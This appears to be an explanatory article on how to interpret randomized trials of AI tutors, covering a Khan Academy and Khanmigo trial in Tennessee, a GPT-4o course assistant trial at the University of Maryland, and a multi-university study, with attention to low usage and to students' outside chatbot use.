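### Adding a tool to what people already use

In an add-on trial, everyone keeps their usual AI and a randomly chosen half gets another tool. Cancer researchers often test drugs this way because withholding the standard treatment would be unethical. The result depends on how much the new tool overlaps with the old one. Suppose a chatbot adds 8 points and a specialised tutor adds 10 for someone who has nothing else. If they help with mostly the same problems, the tutor might add only 2 points for someone who already has the chatbot. A small effect in an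 add-on trial doesn't show that the tool would be useless by itself.

To isolate the effect of an AI component, researchers have to give both groups software that is otherwise identical. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes a trial with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Hamilton County, Tennessee. All used the same mathematics practice platform, which randomly offered either AI help or its ordinary help. Pupils with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but got more of them right. One of the researchers, in a summary apparently of the same experiment, describes the effect on a test a week later as positive but small and imprecise.

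### Khan Academy in Tennessee

That summary comes from *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), which reports a much longer trial in the same district. In 18 middle schools, pupils who were behind in mathematics attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, an online practice platform, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The tutor asks questions and offers hints instead of giving answers. Over two school years, being assigned to the programme raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 standard deviations a year. The estimate for the second year alone was 0.08.

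The trial measured the effect of replacing usual remedial lessons with Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, together. No group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the trial did not compare Khan Academy with and without AI. Control grades had their usual remedial lessons, which included worksheets, small-group teaching and other practice software without a chatbot. Four schools used no software in these lessons, four used only software, and ten used both software and other methods.

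For the effect of Khan Academy alone, Oreopoulos and Low rely on a separate, non-randomized study by Eames and colleagues, which estimated a gain of 0.0047 standard deviations per hour of practice. Pupils assigned to the programme practised for about 10.8 hours in the second year, so the expected gain without AI is

10.8 × 0.0047 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations.

The trial found an effect of 0.08, which leaves 0.03 for the tutor. But the margin of error is about 0.08 even if we treat the earlier estimate as exact, so the tutor may have added nothing or more than doubled the benefit of practice.

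This calculation is itself a chain, and its two links involve different pupils and different alternatives to Khan Academy. Eames and colleagues also found that weaker pupils gain less per hour, so the prediction of 0.05 may be too high for a remedial class. If so, more of the gain could be due to the tutor. But Oreopoulos and Low think that closely supervised sessions made practice more productive, which would mean less of the gain could be due to the tutor.

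They attribute most of the gain to practice because pupils rarely used the tutor. In the second year, 96% of the pupils whose messages they could match to exercises tried it at least once, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but this didn't detectably change how often pupils wrote to it. With so little use, the trial has little assay sensitivity for the tutor itself. It provides good evidence that offering Khanmigo in this form didn't lead to much tutoring, but only weak evidence about how much pupils would learn if they used it.

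Oreopoulos and Low also show how researchers can credit one part of a package with the effect of another. Dividing the programme's effect by the number of chats gives 0.04 standard deviations for each weekly chat, which is implausibly large. The programme increased practice as well as chatting, so this figure includes the benefit of both.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers to emphasise a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated second-year effect on pupils who stayed in the remedial programme all year. This is still the effect of the whole package, and it is too high if pupils who left early kept some of the benefit.

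Control pupils had no AI tutor in their remedial lessons, but they may have used chatbots at home. The trial's test scores, attendance records and platform logs wouldn't show whether a pupil had used ChatGPT for homework. The results therefore apply to using an AI tutor in the lessons, among pupils who may also use AI outside them.

### A course assistant at the University of Maryland

Other AI tools are even harder to ignore in a university trial. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would offer an assistant based on GPT-4o that answered questions from the course materials. Among sections of the same course, students with access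 got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than the control group, and their recorded participation in online course activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, the difference in grades was 0.29 standard deviations (*p* < 0.10).

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the control instructors taught the same courses "without AI". But the researchers noted that students also had access to other AI tools, according to *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026). If they were like the British undergraduates surveyed later that year, about 95% of them used AI in some form. Some may also have used TerpAI, the university's general-purpose assistant. *AI Solutions Update* (University of Maryland, 2025) announced new features for it as the academic year began. The trial therefore compared students who had their usual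 AI tools, including ChatGPT, with students who had those tools plus one more assistant, so it can't show whether students would get better grades without AI.

It isn't even clear that the assistant caused the lower grades. As Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out, only about 15% of students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had just one session. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, and the same share used it in the sections being compared, its effect on their grades would be

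−0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ −2.5 standard deviations.

That would move an average student into the bottom 1%. The same calculation for participation gives a drop of 6 standard deviations, which is not credible. The assistant also wasn't acting mostly as a tutor, since only two instructors had it set at the end of the term to guide students towards an answer instead of giving one.

Something other than use of the assistant must explain much of the difference. With only about 15 instructors on each side, a few strict graders could have influenced the result by chance. Instructors who offered the assistant may also have changed how they taught or used the course website. Or an official assistant may have made students feel freer to use ChatGPT. In that case the trial was an accidental encouragement design, and the relevant measure would be students' total time with any chatbot. The assistant's own logs would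 not include most of that time. Asking both groups about all their AI use each week would help test this. Palmer reports that the university is holding off on expanding access to the assistant, and quotes its provost as saying, "We don't have clear findings from the study."

A later trial found the opposite. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that AI tools designed by instructors raised students' scores by 0.32 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). The tools, courses, and measure of learning all differed from Maryland's. The researchers used scores mostly from supervised paper exams and compared how much each class had changed from earlier results.

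Supervised exams are especially useful when the control group has chatbots, because comparing course grades that include homework may partly mean comparing one AI's work with another's. The researchers also used scores from before any curving. Grades that instructors have adjusted to give every class the same average can't show that one class learned more. But students in the control classes could presumably still study with ChatGPT, so the gain of 0.32 probably also measures what a new tool adds to ordinary AI use.
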